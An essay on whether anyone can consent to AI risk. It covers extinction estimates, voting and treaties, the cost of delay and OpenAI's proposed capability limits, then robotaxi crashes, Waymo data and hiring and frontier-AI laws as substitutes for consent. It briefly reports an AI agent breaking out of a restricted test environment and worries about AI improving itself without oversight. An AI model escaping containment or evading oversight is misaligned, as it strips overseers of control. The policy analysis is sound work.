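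This disagreement does not clear the developers. Suppose someone is 90% sure that LeCun is right and gives Hubinger's 10% figure only a one-in-ten chance of being correct. Her overall estimate is

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10% = 1% over the decade,

which is still about ten times the British limit. To get below the limit, she would have to be about 99% sure that there was no risk at all.

Some critics of the industry distrust all talk of extinction. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, calls it "highly convenient" for executives who would rather not address the harm their products already do. That is a good reason to be suspicious of the executives, and Bengio has an interest too, since he raises money for research on the danger. But these interests do not show that the risk is small. The objection about consent also applies to existing harms,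 since nobody asked the people living near xAI's turbines for permission.

### Whose vote would count

Suppose the US Congress, after a long public debate, voted to let American companies build superintelligence despite a 1% chance of extinction. That would be far better than leaving the decision to the companies. Americans who disagreed would have had a say, and they could try to replace the politicians who voted for it.

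Congress can bind people in the United States because it answers to them, at least in principle, but they are only about 4% of the world's population. Congress does not answer to a farmer in Kenya, and it has no more right to accept a risk of death on her behalf than the Kenyan parliament has to accept one for Americans. Countries also endanger foreigners in other ways, such as by emitting carbon dioxide, but those foreigners have grounds to object to that too.

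Children cannot vote, but governments routinely make decisions for them. Those decisions are supposed to be in the children's interests, and children have more years to lose than the politicians do. The position of future people is less clear, because they would never exist if humanity died out, and philosophers dispute whether that wrongs anyone. But if AI left people alive and permanently powerless, later generations would have to live with a decision they could not reverse.

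That irreversibility is also a problem for present voters. People who lose an election usually accept the result partly because they may win the next one. They could later reverse a city's vote to admit robotaxis, but nobody could reverse a decision that had ended in extinction. This seems a good reason to require more than a bare majority for such a decision, as many countries do for changes to their constitutions.

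An international decision would cover more people, but every available procedure has serious faults. If all 193 members of the United Nations had to agree, and each was 99% likely to do so, the chance of unanimity would be

0.99^193 ≈ 14%.

A majority vote in the UN General Assembly would avoid that problem, but it would give Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, the same vote as India, with 1.4 billion. In the Security Council, five countries have a veto, including the United States and China, which have the leading AI companies. Many governments are not accountable to their people, so their agreement would be weak evidence that their people had accepted the risk.

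No existing body can authorise a risk to humanity in the way a town council can authorise robotaxis. But authorisation is a matter of degree. In The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Bengio wants countries to govern AI through institutions, treaties and democratic safeguards. A treaty backed by governments that represent most of the world's people would have much more authority than a decision by a few company boards. Even with such a treaty, the risk would not be acceptable if the evidence was poor or most of the benefits went to a few countries.

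### What the public says

Opinion polls can show whether the public buy-in that the statement asks for exists, but they cannot authorise anything. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the Future of Life Institute's own polling of American adults put agreement at 64% when the statement came out, with 5% supporting the status quo. The 64% combined people who thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable with people who thought nobody should ever develop it. The 5% supported fast, unregulated development.

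These options favour caution, because few people will say they want something before it is proven safe. A question that mentioned cures for cancer might get a different answer. Noetel's Australian survey did mention costs and benefits. Most respondents would accept a long delay to make AI safer, but only half refused a small risk of catastrophe in return for large benefits.

The answers suggest that most people in these two countries would not approve of the present race. They don't show what people would approve of, and the statement does not specify whose buy-in is needed or how much. Few pollsters have asked these questions in poor countries, where people might have more to gain from AI that worked, and where they have even less say in how companies build it.

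### The bomb and the collider

A few scientists have already had to decide whether to risk the whole planet. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller, who was working on the atomic bomb, suggested that its heat might ignite the atmosphere. His colleague Hans Bethe calculated that this was extremely unlikely, and in July 1945 the American government secretly tested the bomb in New Mexico, without warning the people who lived nearby or the rest of the world. Teller and two other physicists wrote up the calculations in a report the following year, which found that the fireball would lose energy faster than burning nitrogen could supply it.

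The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, and reported in 1959 that he would have stopped if the chance of destroying the earth had been more than about three in a million. Other physicists doubted that anyone had calculated such a figure. Hubinger's estimate is more than 30,000 times the reported limit, and a handful of people had chosen even that limit for everyone.

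Particle colliders are a more reassuring case. Before CERN, the European physics laboratory, switched on its Large Hadron Collider in 2008, some people feared it might create a black hole or an exotic form of matter that would consume the earth. CERN had about 20 member states, and nobody asked other countries for permission. But its physicists published a safety review that anyone could check. The review's main argument was that cosmic rays had been causing more energetic collisions on Earth and other bodies for billions of years without destroying them.

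The review makes CERN's decision much easier to defend, even though the laboratory had no more authority over humanity than an AI company has. People have little need to vote on a risk when there is strong public evidence that it is negligible. AI developers have nothing comparable to the cosmic-ray evidence, because no superintelligence has ever occurred in nature. Some of their own staff also think the danger is large.

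### The cost of waiting

People who want to build superintelligence quickly can reply that waiting is deadly too. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of the diseases that kill them. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a dangerous operation when refusing it is also risky.

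The simplest version of the argument uses life expectancy. The average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence reduced everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, people would live for another

1/0.0007 ≈ 1,400 years

on average. Suppose that launching it immediately has a probability x of killing everyone. The launch increases life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 97%.

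If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the launch would increase life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 60 > 40, which means x < 33%.

Bostrom does not recommend accepting a 97% risk, and says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Later models account for risk falling while people wait and for most people's unwillingness to bet their lives on a coin flip to double them. In many of these models, the best course is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before releasing it, because researchers can learn most about safety once they have the real system to test. Old, sick and poor people generally do better with an earlier launch, since they have less to lose and less time to wait.

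The models probably exaggerate the cost of a short delay. They assume a constant risk of death before the launch, which for a life expectancy of 40 years is 1 in 40 a year. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or only about 1 in 130 of the world's 8.2 billion people, because most people are not yet old. One percentage point of extinction risk is equivalent to 82 million expected deaths. So even if superintelligence would immediately end all death, a year's delay would save lives overall if it reduced the risk by more than

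62 million ÷ 82 million ≈ 0.76 percentage points.

If the risk is 10%, safety researchers would have to remove less than a tenth of it in that year. This calculation, like Bostrom's, leaves out everyone who might live in the future.

The comparison with surgery has a different weakness, because a surgical patient chooses the operation. An 85-year-old with cancer might sensibly accept a 10% chance of immediate death for a good chance of a cure. The parents of a healthy child might refuse, and a surgeon would ordinarily have to respect that. A company that launches superintelligence exposes both the 85-year-old and the child to the risk, whatever they or the parents would choose. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58 and hopes to reach 65, calls the case for rushing "abhorrent" in present circumstances (*Full speed ahead*).

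The 85-year-old could answer that a ban would take away her chance of a cure, so the child's parents are deciding for her too. She has a real complaint, but the ban would leave her with the illness she already has, while the launch would expose the child to a new danger. Many people think this difference matters, and that a dying person may ask others for help but may not risk their lives without their consent. A utilitarian, who judges actions only by their consequences for everyone's wellbeing, would disagree.

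So the argument from delay cannot supply the missing permission, but it does show that a ban would also do harm. Those who want a ban owe the dying an explanation, and perhaps faster work on medical AI without the same danger. Bostrom accepts that a medical breakthrough from more limited systems could justify a much longer wait. Anyone who designs a pause also has to deal with the dangers he lists. For example, research might move to secret military projects, or faster computers might accumulate and make progress explosive once the pause ended.

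### What a benevolent planner would accept

The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask a similar question in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They imagine a benevolent planner acting for all of humanity, and ask how much risk of extinction the planner would tolerate in exchange for faster economic growth, and how much the planner would pay to avoid that risk.

In the model, AI can do every economically valuable task better than people and permanently takes over the main economic decisions. If its goals match human interests, growth is limited mainly by how fast computers and robots multiply. Computing power has grown by 20 to 30% a year, about ten times as fast as the world economy. If its goals do not match, people may die out at once or later. The planner compares these futures by adding up human wellbeing over time.

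The answer depends heavily on whether wealth can make life better without limit. A simplified example, with invented numbers, shows why. Let c be a person's income as a multiple of today's, and let extinction score 0. Two ways of scoring a year of life are

with a ceiling: 7 − 1/c, and

without a ceiling: 6 + ln c.

Both give today's life a score of 6 and value a small pay rise equally. If AI makes everyone 1,000 times richer, life scores almost 7 on the first scale and about 12.9 on the second. The planner will accept a probability p of extinction if (1 − p) times the new score is more than 6, which gives

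with a ceiling: p < 14%, and

without a ceiling: p < 54%.

If AI makes everyone a million times richer, the second limit rises to 70%, but the first stays at 14%. Once people have everything that money can usefully buy, more growth cannot compensate them for a risk of death.

Growiec and Prettner consider a ceiling more realistic. With one, the planner in their model would pay a great deal to reduce even a small risk of extinction, and might prefer not to develop the technology at all if the risk could not be eliminated. Without one, the planner might take the gamble but would still pay a lot to make it safer. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. Their model leaves out accidents and deliberate misuse, which would raise the total risk.

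Bostrom's calculation favours more risk mainly because it counts longer lives as well as greater wealth. A planner who expected AI to cure ageing would accept more danger than one who expected it only to make people rich. So the result depends on a forecast of the benefits that is at least as uncertain as the forecast of the risk.

Even a planner with perfect forecasts could not give permission, because nobody appointed the planner. The planner is a hypothetical figure used to add up everyone's wellbeing, and its approval is only a kind of hypothetical agreement. A developer who relied on that approval would have an argument that people ought to agree, but would not have asked them, like the man who took his neighbour's bicycle and left twice its value. The planner also cares about everyone equally and faces no commercial pressure, which is not true of any company. The planner's refusal is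 therefore more informative than its approval. If a planner who wanted only the best for humanity would reject the gamble, a company that stands to profit from it can hardly claim to be taking it for humanity's benefit.

### If others will build it anyway

Developers often say that if they stopped, less careful companies or countries would build the same systems. Suppose a careful company's superintelligence would have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival's would have a 15% chance. If the careful company stays out, the risk is 15%. If it competes and has an even chance of finishing first, the risk is

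0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 15% = 10%.

On these figures, the company makes everyone safer by taking part. But a second competitor may also make both of them hurry. If that raises their risks to 8% and 22%, then the total is

0.5 × 8% + 0.5 × 22% = 15%,

and the company has achieved nothing by joining. Benton believes that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety, because falling behind costs too much. Bengio rejects the argument from competition altogether, on the grounds that neither the United States nor China, nor any of the companies, is prepared to build such systems safely.

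Bengio also recalls that in 1946 the United States offered to put atomic weapons under international control. The plan failed within a year because neither side would leave the race first. The Soviet Union went on to build a bomb, which supports the developers' argument in one respect. But in 1963 the two countries and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, which shows that rivals can sometimes jointly accept a limit that none of them would accept alone.

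At most, competition excuses a company that would stop if the others did. Lennard notes that in September 2026 Altman, Elon Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, all urged a slowdown. If they meant it, they should support an enforceable agreement and help to make it work. A company that lobbied against one could not keep saying that its rivals left it no choice. Even a company with a good excuse still imposes the risk on people who have not accepted it.

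### Technologies that nobody agreed to

Nobody held a world vote on electricity, cars or the internet, and people would probably be much worse off if inventors had needed one. This is a good reason not to require everybody's consent for every new technology. It also makes a literal reading of one sentence in Bengio's letter, "No level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable", hard to defend, because no one could show that any powerful technology has no such risk.

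However, people have put up with harmful inventions such as leaded petrol as well as useful ones such as electric light, and putting up with something does not make it right. Earlier inventions also spread slowly enough for people to learn from the first accidents, as cities did when they set speed limits after cars began to kill pedestrians. A superintelligence that caused extinction would leave nobody to learn from the mistake. The builders of the first cars did not estimate a 10% chance that cars would kill everyone, so cars are a poor precedent for accepting such a risk.

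### Limits that the companies would agree among themselves

On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, quotes their two principles, that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and that companies should have to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control over its future (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

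Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested that each company commit not to cross a common limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a particular milestone. The limits would rely partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where a lower score is better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options.

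Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published the company's own figures, offered to collaborate, and wrote that AI must not improve itself without human oversight. But he argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training, in which a model learns from the results of its attempts at tasks. Perplexity is measured before that stage, so a company could stay within the limit and still make its models much more capable.

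Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that at a fixed perplexity, models that anyone can download have gained capabilities about 52% as fast as they have overall. If the same holds for the leading companies' models, which is uncertain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

A better measure would not settle who is entitled to set the limit. Under the proposal, the companies would give one another permission to go further, as the owners of several chemical works might agree on how much chlorine each could store. If the owners kept to a strict agreement, their neighbours would be safer, and no owner could use the excuse that rivals will not stop. But the neighbours would not have authorised the risk. Downes calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. Constantin observes that OpenAI does not say where the first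 limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen if one did not.

OpenAI reports that in September it temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models after an AI agent broke out of a restricted test environment, and that the pause somewhat weakened its competitive position. The company also accepts that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but it does not say how people in Kenya, or even in California, could take part in that decision. Meanwhile, OpenAI says in *People must remain in control of the future* that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

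## Which safeguards can do the work that consent would have done?

No existing body can authorise a risk to all of humanity, but a state can authorise robotaxis, and a city can set rules for hiring software. Such decisions do not amount to consent by pedestrians or job applicants, but may still give them much of what consent would have.

Consent gives a surgical patient several protections at once. Other institutions can provide these protections separately to people whom nobody asked.

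| What consent provides | Substitute | For the applicant | For the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Notice | A message that a program will score her | Public crash records |
| A chance to refuse | Opt-out | A human reader instead | Nothing practical |
| Control over the terms | Participation | A say in what the program may measure | A say in speeds and routes |
| A way out | Appeal or withdrawal | A second look at her score | A regulator that can take the cars off the road |
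| Someone to hold responsible | Liability and compensation | Damages, if she can prove a wrong | Damages for an injury |

Notice is usually the cheapest substitute for consent, but by itself it is of little use to someone who cannot refuse, as with the hospital's sepsis warnings.

### New technology as an experiment

Van de Poel calls a technology experimental while people have little experience of using it. Google Glass, a pair of spectacles with a built-in computer, was experimental in this sense, but a new bridge of a familiar design is not. Nobody can predict all the effects of an experimental technology, so whoever introduces it will discover some of them by seeing what happens to people.

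Van de Poel took the requirements for medical experiments on people from the Nuremberg Code, the Helsinki Declaration and the main American regulation, and sorted them under four principles of medical ethics. He then adapted them into a framework of 16 conditions for technologies whose risks may be unknown and whose subjects nobody can list.

| Principle | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | Try other reasonable ways of learning about the risks first; monitor the effects and protect privacy; be able and willing to adapt or stop; contain the risks; scale up deliberately; stay flexible and avoid lock-in; do not undermine resilience |
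| Doing good | Have reason to expect social benefits; make clear who is responsible for what |
| Respecting autonomy | Inform the subjects; get approval from democratically legitimate bodies; let subjects influence the experiment; let them withdraw |
| Justice | Leave out vulnerable people, or give them extra protection or particular benefits; share hazards and benefits fairly; make harm reversible or, if that is impossible, compensate for it |

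Releasing a system gradually limits the damage from an unforeseen fault. If a fault harms one user in 1,000, a release to 5,000 people will harm about five, which may be enough to reveal it. A release to 100 million would harm about 100,000. But a small release reveals little if the harm takes decades to appear, as with leaded petrol, or if the danger is a single rare disaster.

Van de Poel asks for both the possibility of stopping and the willingness to stop. A company may be able to turn its system off but choose not to because it would lose customers. The condition therefore works better if someone outside the company can order it to stop.

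Approval by a democratically legitimate body replaces each person's consent. Van de Poel recognises that a majority could use this approval to sacrifice a few people for everyone else's benefit. The conditions on influence, withdrawal and justice should prevent that. One of these conditions, that harm be reversed or compensated, also gives a company a reason to prefer experiments it can undo.

On benefits, van de Poel requires only a reasonable expectation that the experiment will do society some good, because people don't know enough about a new technology to weigh its benefits against its risks. This condition seems too easy to meet, since almost any company can say that it expects its product to do some good. The other conditions must therefore rule out most of the bad experiments.

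Withdrawal is often impossible. A pedestrian, for example, can leave a robotaxi trial only by leaving the street. Mollen (2025) argues in the thesis *Prototype Ethics* that researchers testing technology in everyday surroundings could not uphold informed consent or the right to withdraw without severely altering the tests.

Van de Poel intends each condition to be binding unless a stronger moral reason overrides it. Philosophical Disquisitions' *New Technologies as Social Experiments* (2016) asks whether any of the conditions are essential and whether society could discard others for the sake of progress. Driverless cars are a good test case because companies have met only some of the conditions.

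### Two crashes

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software repeatedly switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, and it did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The safety driver, an employee who was supposed to take over in an emergency, was not watching the road.

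The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg was a Volvo whose built-in emergency braking Uber had disabled so that it wouldn't interfere with the experimental software. The test therefore gave Herzberg less protection than an ordinary Volvo would have. *Three Principles for Testing Safety-Critical Robotics and AI In Public* (Millar and Heppner, 2023) compares this with a rule in medical trials that patients must not lose the standard treatment because they are in an experiment. The paper proposes requiring companies to leave existing safeguards in place, tell the public about tests and report harmful incidents more fully.

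Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment, but did not charge Uber. The driver had failed at her job, but Uber had chosen to disable the brakes and had cut the number of employees in each car from two to one, so it was odd that she alone bore criminal responsibility.

California had stricter rules than Arizona. In August 2023 its Public Utilities Commission voted three to one to let Waymo and Cruise, a General Motors company, charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour. City officials objected that the cars were getting in the way of fire crews. The vote was a form of democratic approval, but an indirect one, because the governor appoints the commissioners. San Francisco, whose residents were most exposed to the risk, had no veto.

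On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped. It then misclassified the collision and pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits about three weeks later, partly because the company had not been open about the dragging. Cruise later admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

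The DMV's ability to stop Cruise's cars from operating worked in this case, but only after the injury, and it depended on monitoring. If the DMV had never learned that the car dragged the woman, it might have treated the crash as mostly the other driver's fault, and Cruise might have kept its permits.

### Waymo's record

Waymo's robotaxis now provide much better evidence than either company had. By June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo estimates that average human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have had about 58 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, while its cars had about three. For crashes that injured a pedestrian, the figures are 93 and seven.

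An independent study found a difference in the same direction. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), working for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, read descriptions of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes that met this test per mile than human drivers.

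The size of the improvement is less certain. The institute found a reduction of only 35% in San Francisco, compared with 76% in Phoenix, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). In Waymo's own figures for crashes with injuries, the reduction is larger in San Francisco, at 90%, than in Phoenix, at 71%. The institute also counts crashes that only damage the cars, and Waymo adjusts for which parts of each city its cars use most. The pedestrian probably cares more about injuries than damage to cars, so Waymo's measure suits her better, even though Waymo has an interest in the result.

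Figures per mile also leave out how far the cars drive. Nearly half of the miles that Waymo now drives in California carry no passenger, Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports. Suppose that a robotaxi drives two miles for every mile that a private car would have driven. Compared with the private car, it would then cause

2 × 7/93 ≈ 15%

as many crashes that injure pedestrians, which is still an 85% reduction. But if the passengers would otherwise have walked or taken a bus, the robotaxi adds to the traffic and may add to the danger.

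Deaths are too rare for a firm conclusion. Americans cause roughly 1.2 road deaths for every 100 million miles they drive, or about three in the distance Waymo has covered. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have at most one death in that distance about 16% of the time.

### How far the conditions are met

Waymo scaled up in stages, but quickly. It grew from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*. California's rules require companies to test with a safety driver, then without one, before they apply to deploy their cars. Fredly (2026), in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*, puts the minimum for ordinary cars at 50,000 miles in each phase.

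That minimum proves very little. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have 3.77 crashes with injuries per million miles, which is about 0.19 in 50,000 miles. A car five times as dangerous as a human driver would have an expected 0.94 such crashes, and the chance that it had none would be

e^−0.94 ≈ 39%.

Regulators therefore have to keep watching after deployment. Since April 2026 the California DMV has been able to limit a company's fleet size, locations and speeds, or keep its cars off the road in bad weather, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. These powers make it easier to intervene, because an official who can only ban a service may hesitate over a moderate problem. Since July the police have also been able to issue notices to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and KTVU's *Autonomous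 vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* reports that the company can lose its permit for repeated or severe violations. That threat matters more than a fine, because a fine of several hundred dollars "doesn't mean much to a big company", as the safety expert Philip Koopman told ABC7 San Francisco.

Monitoring has already found faults that averages don't show. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars that might enter closed construction zones (Miller, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, 2026). Some cars had also driven past school buses displaying flashing red lights or stop signs. Waymo issued a recall for this in December 2025 and said it had already updated the software in every affected car. On 9 November 2026 federal regulators opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents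 had happened after it (Reuters, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Children getting off a bus are the kind of vulnerable people van de Poel would give extra protection.

The resilience condition also needs attention because thousands of cars that share software can all fail in the same way at once, whereas a human driver who panics blocks one junction. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stalled at dark traffic lights and blocked some streets.

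Waymo's service in California thus does well on benefit, monitoring and whether it can be stopped. But state agencies, not the cities, approve it. Residents can influence it mostly by commenting at hearings, and pedestrians cannot opt out of it.

### What good results excuse

An AI system's good results are a reasonable excuse for not letting people opt out of it. A pedestrian could not opt out of the risk from human drivers either, and she is probably safer when a robotaxi replaces one. If she could order robotaxis off her street, she might expose her neighbours to worse drivers.

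Good results do not excuse starting without safeguards. Uber presumably also hoped that its cars would become safer than human drivers. No company has good results at the beginning, so the early conditions have to protect people until it does. A company that skipped those conditions and happened to have no crashes would have been lucky, like Hansson's engineer whose bridge held.

Results also cannot replace monitoring or the power to stop a system, because last year's record is weak evidence about this year's software unless somebody keeps checking. These two conditions come closest to being essential. Public approval is less urgent for a system with Waymo's record than for an untested one, but it still matters to people who object to the companies' power over their streets.

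### Notice, explanation and appeal in Europe

For decisions about individuals, the law can provide substitutes for consent that a pedestrian could not use. Under the EU AI Act, an organisation that uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about people must tell them it is doing so. Anyone significantly affected by such a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Hiring software generally counts as high-risk, so these rules would address much of the applicant's complaint.

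The duties for high-risk systems will not help her yet, because in May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for hiring and similar uses. The right to an explanation covers only systems that those rules classify as high-risk, so it can do little before then. The delay does not cover the Act's general duty to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot. But such notices work only if people take them in, and most readers in the German experiment on labelled texts apparently did not take in the labels.

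European data protection law already provides a kind of appeal. Since 2018, people have generally had a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. Where the law permits such a decision, they can usually ask for a human to review it. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. A job applicant could make the same argument about a ranking that decides whether anyone reads her CV.

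An appeal is easiest to use when people know what happened and many of them have the same complaint. In August 2020, after exams were cancelled because of the pandemic, a statistical formula lowered about 39% of the A-level grades that teachers in England had recommended. Students knew their teachers and their own work, and they protested in the streets. The government dropped the formula within days. An applicant who gets a polite rejection has no group to protest with and may not know there is anything to appeal against.

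### New York City's hiring law

New York City combines notice with audits. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain hiring programs to commission a yearly independent bias audit, publish a summary of it, and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the program. The notice must tell candidates how to request another selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one.

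The audit compares how often the program selects people from different groups. If it selects 30% of men and 21% of women, the impact ratio for women is

21% ÷ 30% = 0.7.

American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.7 and keep using the tool, although a rejected candidate might use the figure in a discrimination suit. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity but not age, so it would not have detected the bias the older applicants allege against Workday.

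Few employers have published audit reports or notices. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13. The others may not have broken the law, because it applies only to programs that replace or substantially assist human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether an employer that published nothing is ignoring the law or has no duty under it.

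Candidates have hardly used the law either. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city had received only two complaints in two years. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential ones. New York's applicants have had better protection on paper than most Americans, but to complain, a candidate would have to realize that a notice was missing, suspect that a program had scored her and know where to go.

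The law would work better if the city itself found out which employers use such a program. It could require every large employer to state publicly whether it uses one, and check a random sample. Employers would then have to give a false answer to hide a program, rather than say nothing.

### Reports and audits for frontier AI

Frontier models have too many uses and too many possible victims for individual notice to help much, so American states have turned to reports and audits. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter usual deadline of 72 hours, according to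 The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law takes effect on the same day. It will be the first state law to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

These laws give information to officials rather than to the people at risk. California exempts the incident reports from public records requests and will publish only anonymised summaries. Secrecy is sensible when a report describes a weakness that criminals could use, but it prevents people outside the government from judging whether officials reacted properly, which San Franciscans could do after the Cruise crash.

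The laws may also miss important models. California defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that Anthropic had trained most of the models it released that year with less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. The duty to report incidents may not cover those models, even if Anthropic must publish a framework because of a larger one.

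Independent audits could correct a developer's optimism about its own work. But if the developer's framework is weak, an auditor who checks only whether the developer followed it can truthfully give a good report. The auditor would need access to the developer's models and records, and a reason not to please the company paying for the audit. None of the Illinois audits has happened yet, so nobody knows how well they will work.

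California also protects employees who report serious dangers. This protection may matter as much as the formal reports, because an incident a company conceals will become known only if somebody reports it.

### Who pays

Liability works best for injuries such as those in the Cruise case, where the victim and the car that dragged her were both known, the car had recorded the event, and the company could afford to pay. A pedestrian can sue a robotaxi company without having a contract with it.

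European law is about to make such claims easier. A new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and its definition of a product includes software. The manufacturer of a defective AI system must pay for deaths, injuries and some property damage even if it was not careless. A court can presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses to disclose relevant evidence, which helps victims because the company holds the records.

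The directive does not cover discrimination or purely financial losses, so it would not help an applicant whom a program misjudged. She would have to rely on discrimination or data protection law. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made some of those claims easier to prove.

Liability can also prevent harm, because a company that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to avoid them. This incentive weakens when victims cannot trace the harm to the company or when the damage would exceed what the company is worth. A company worth $10 billion loses the same amount in a $10 billion disaster as in a $10 trillion one, so the threat of lawsuits gives it no extra reason to prevent the larger disaster.

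### Do safeguards only make the risk look legitimate?

Critics suspect that many of these safeguards mainly protect the companies. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 such policies and found that people are generally unable to provide the oversight expected of them, and that the policies can make faulty algorithms seem legitimate. Notices and audits raise the same suspicion, because an employer that posts a notice and a bias audit may treat applicants exactly as before and use the documents to answer complaints.

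The objection is right about safeguards that can never change an operator's behaviour. They cannot replace consent, because a patient's refusal does change what a surgeon may do. After the Cruise crash, the DMV took the company's driverless cars off the road, but when a New York audit finds a low impact ratio, the city's law requires only publication.

However, removing weak safeguards would leave the risk in place. Wright and colleagues could not have shown how few audits employers publish if the law had not required employers to publish them, and the Comptroller could not have criticised the city if the city had no duty to enforce the law. Weak rules can give people the evidence they need to demand stronger ones. A weak rule does the most harm when people trust it too much. An older applicant who reads that an employer's program has passed its bias audit might reasonably conclude that the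 program treats her fairly, even though nobody tested it for age bias.

### Harms beyond repair

Once some harms have happened, none of these safeguards can repair them. Uber reached a settlement with members of Herzberg's family, but it could not compensate Herzberg, who had died. An applicant whom a program wrongly rejected ten years ago might get damages, but they would not give her the career she would have had.

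When nobody can trace the victims, a regulator may still fine the operator, but it cannot recall a downloaded model. After a catastrophe on the scale some AI researchers fear, there might be no courts or regulators left. Only safeguards that work beforehand can help against such harms: testing, containing the risk, scaling up slowly, and requiring permission from a public body that can refuse it.
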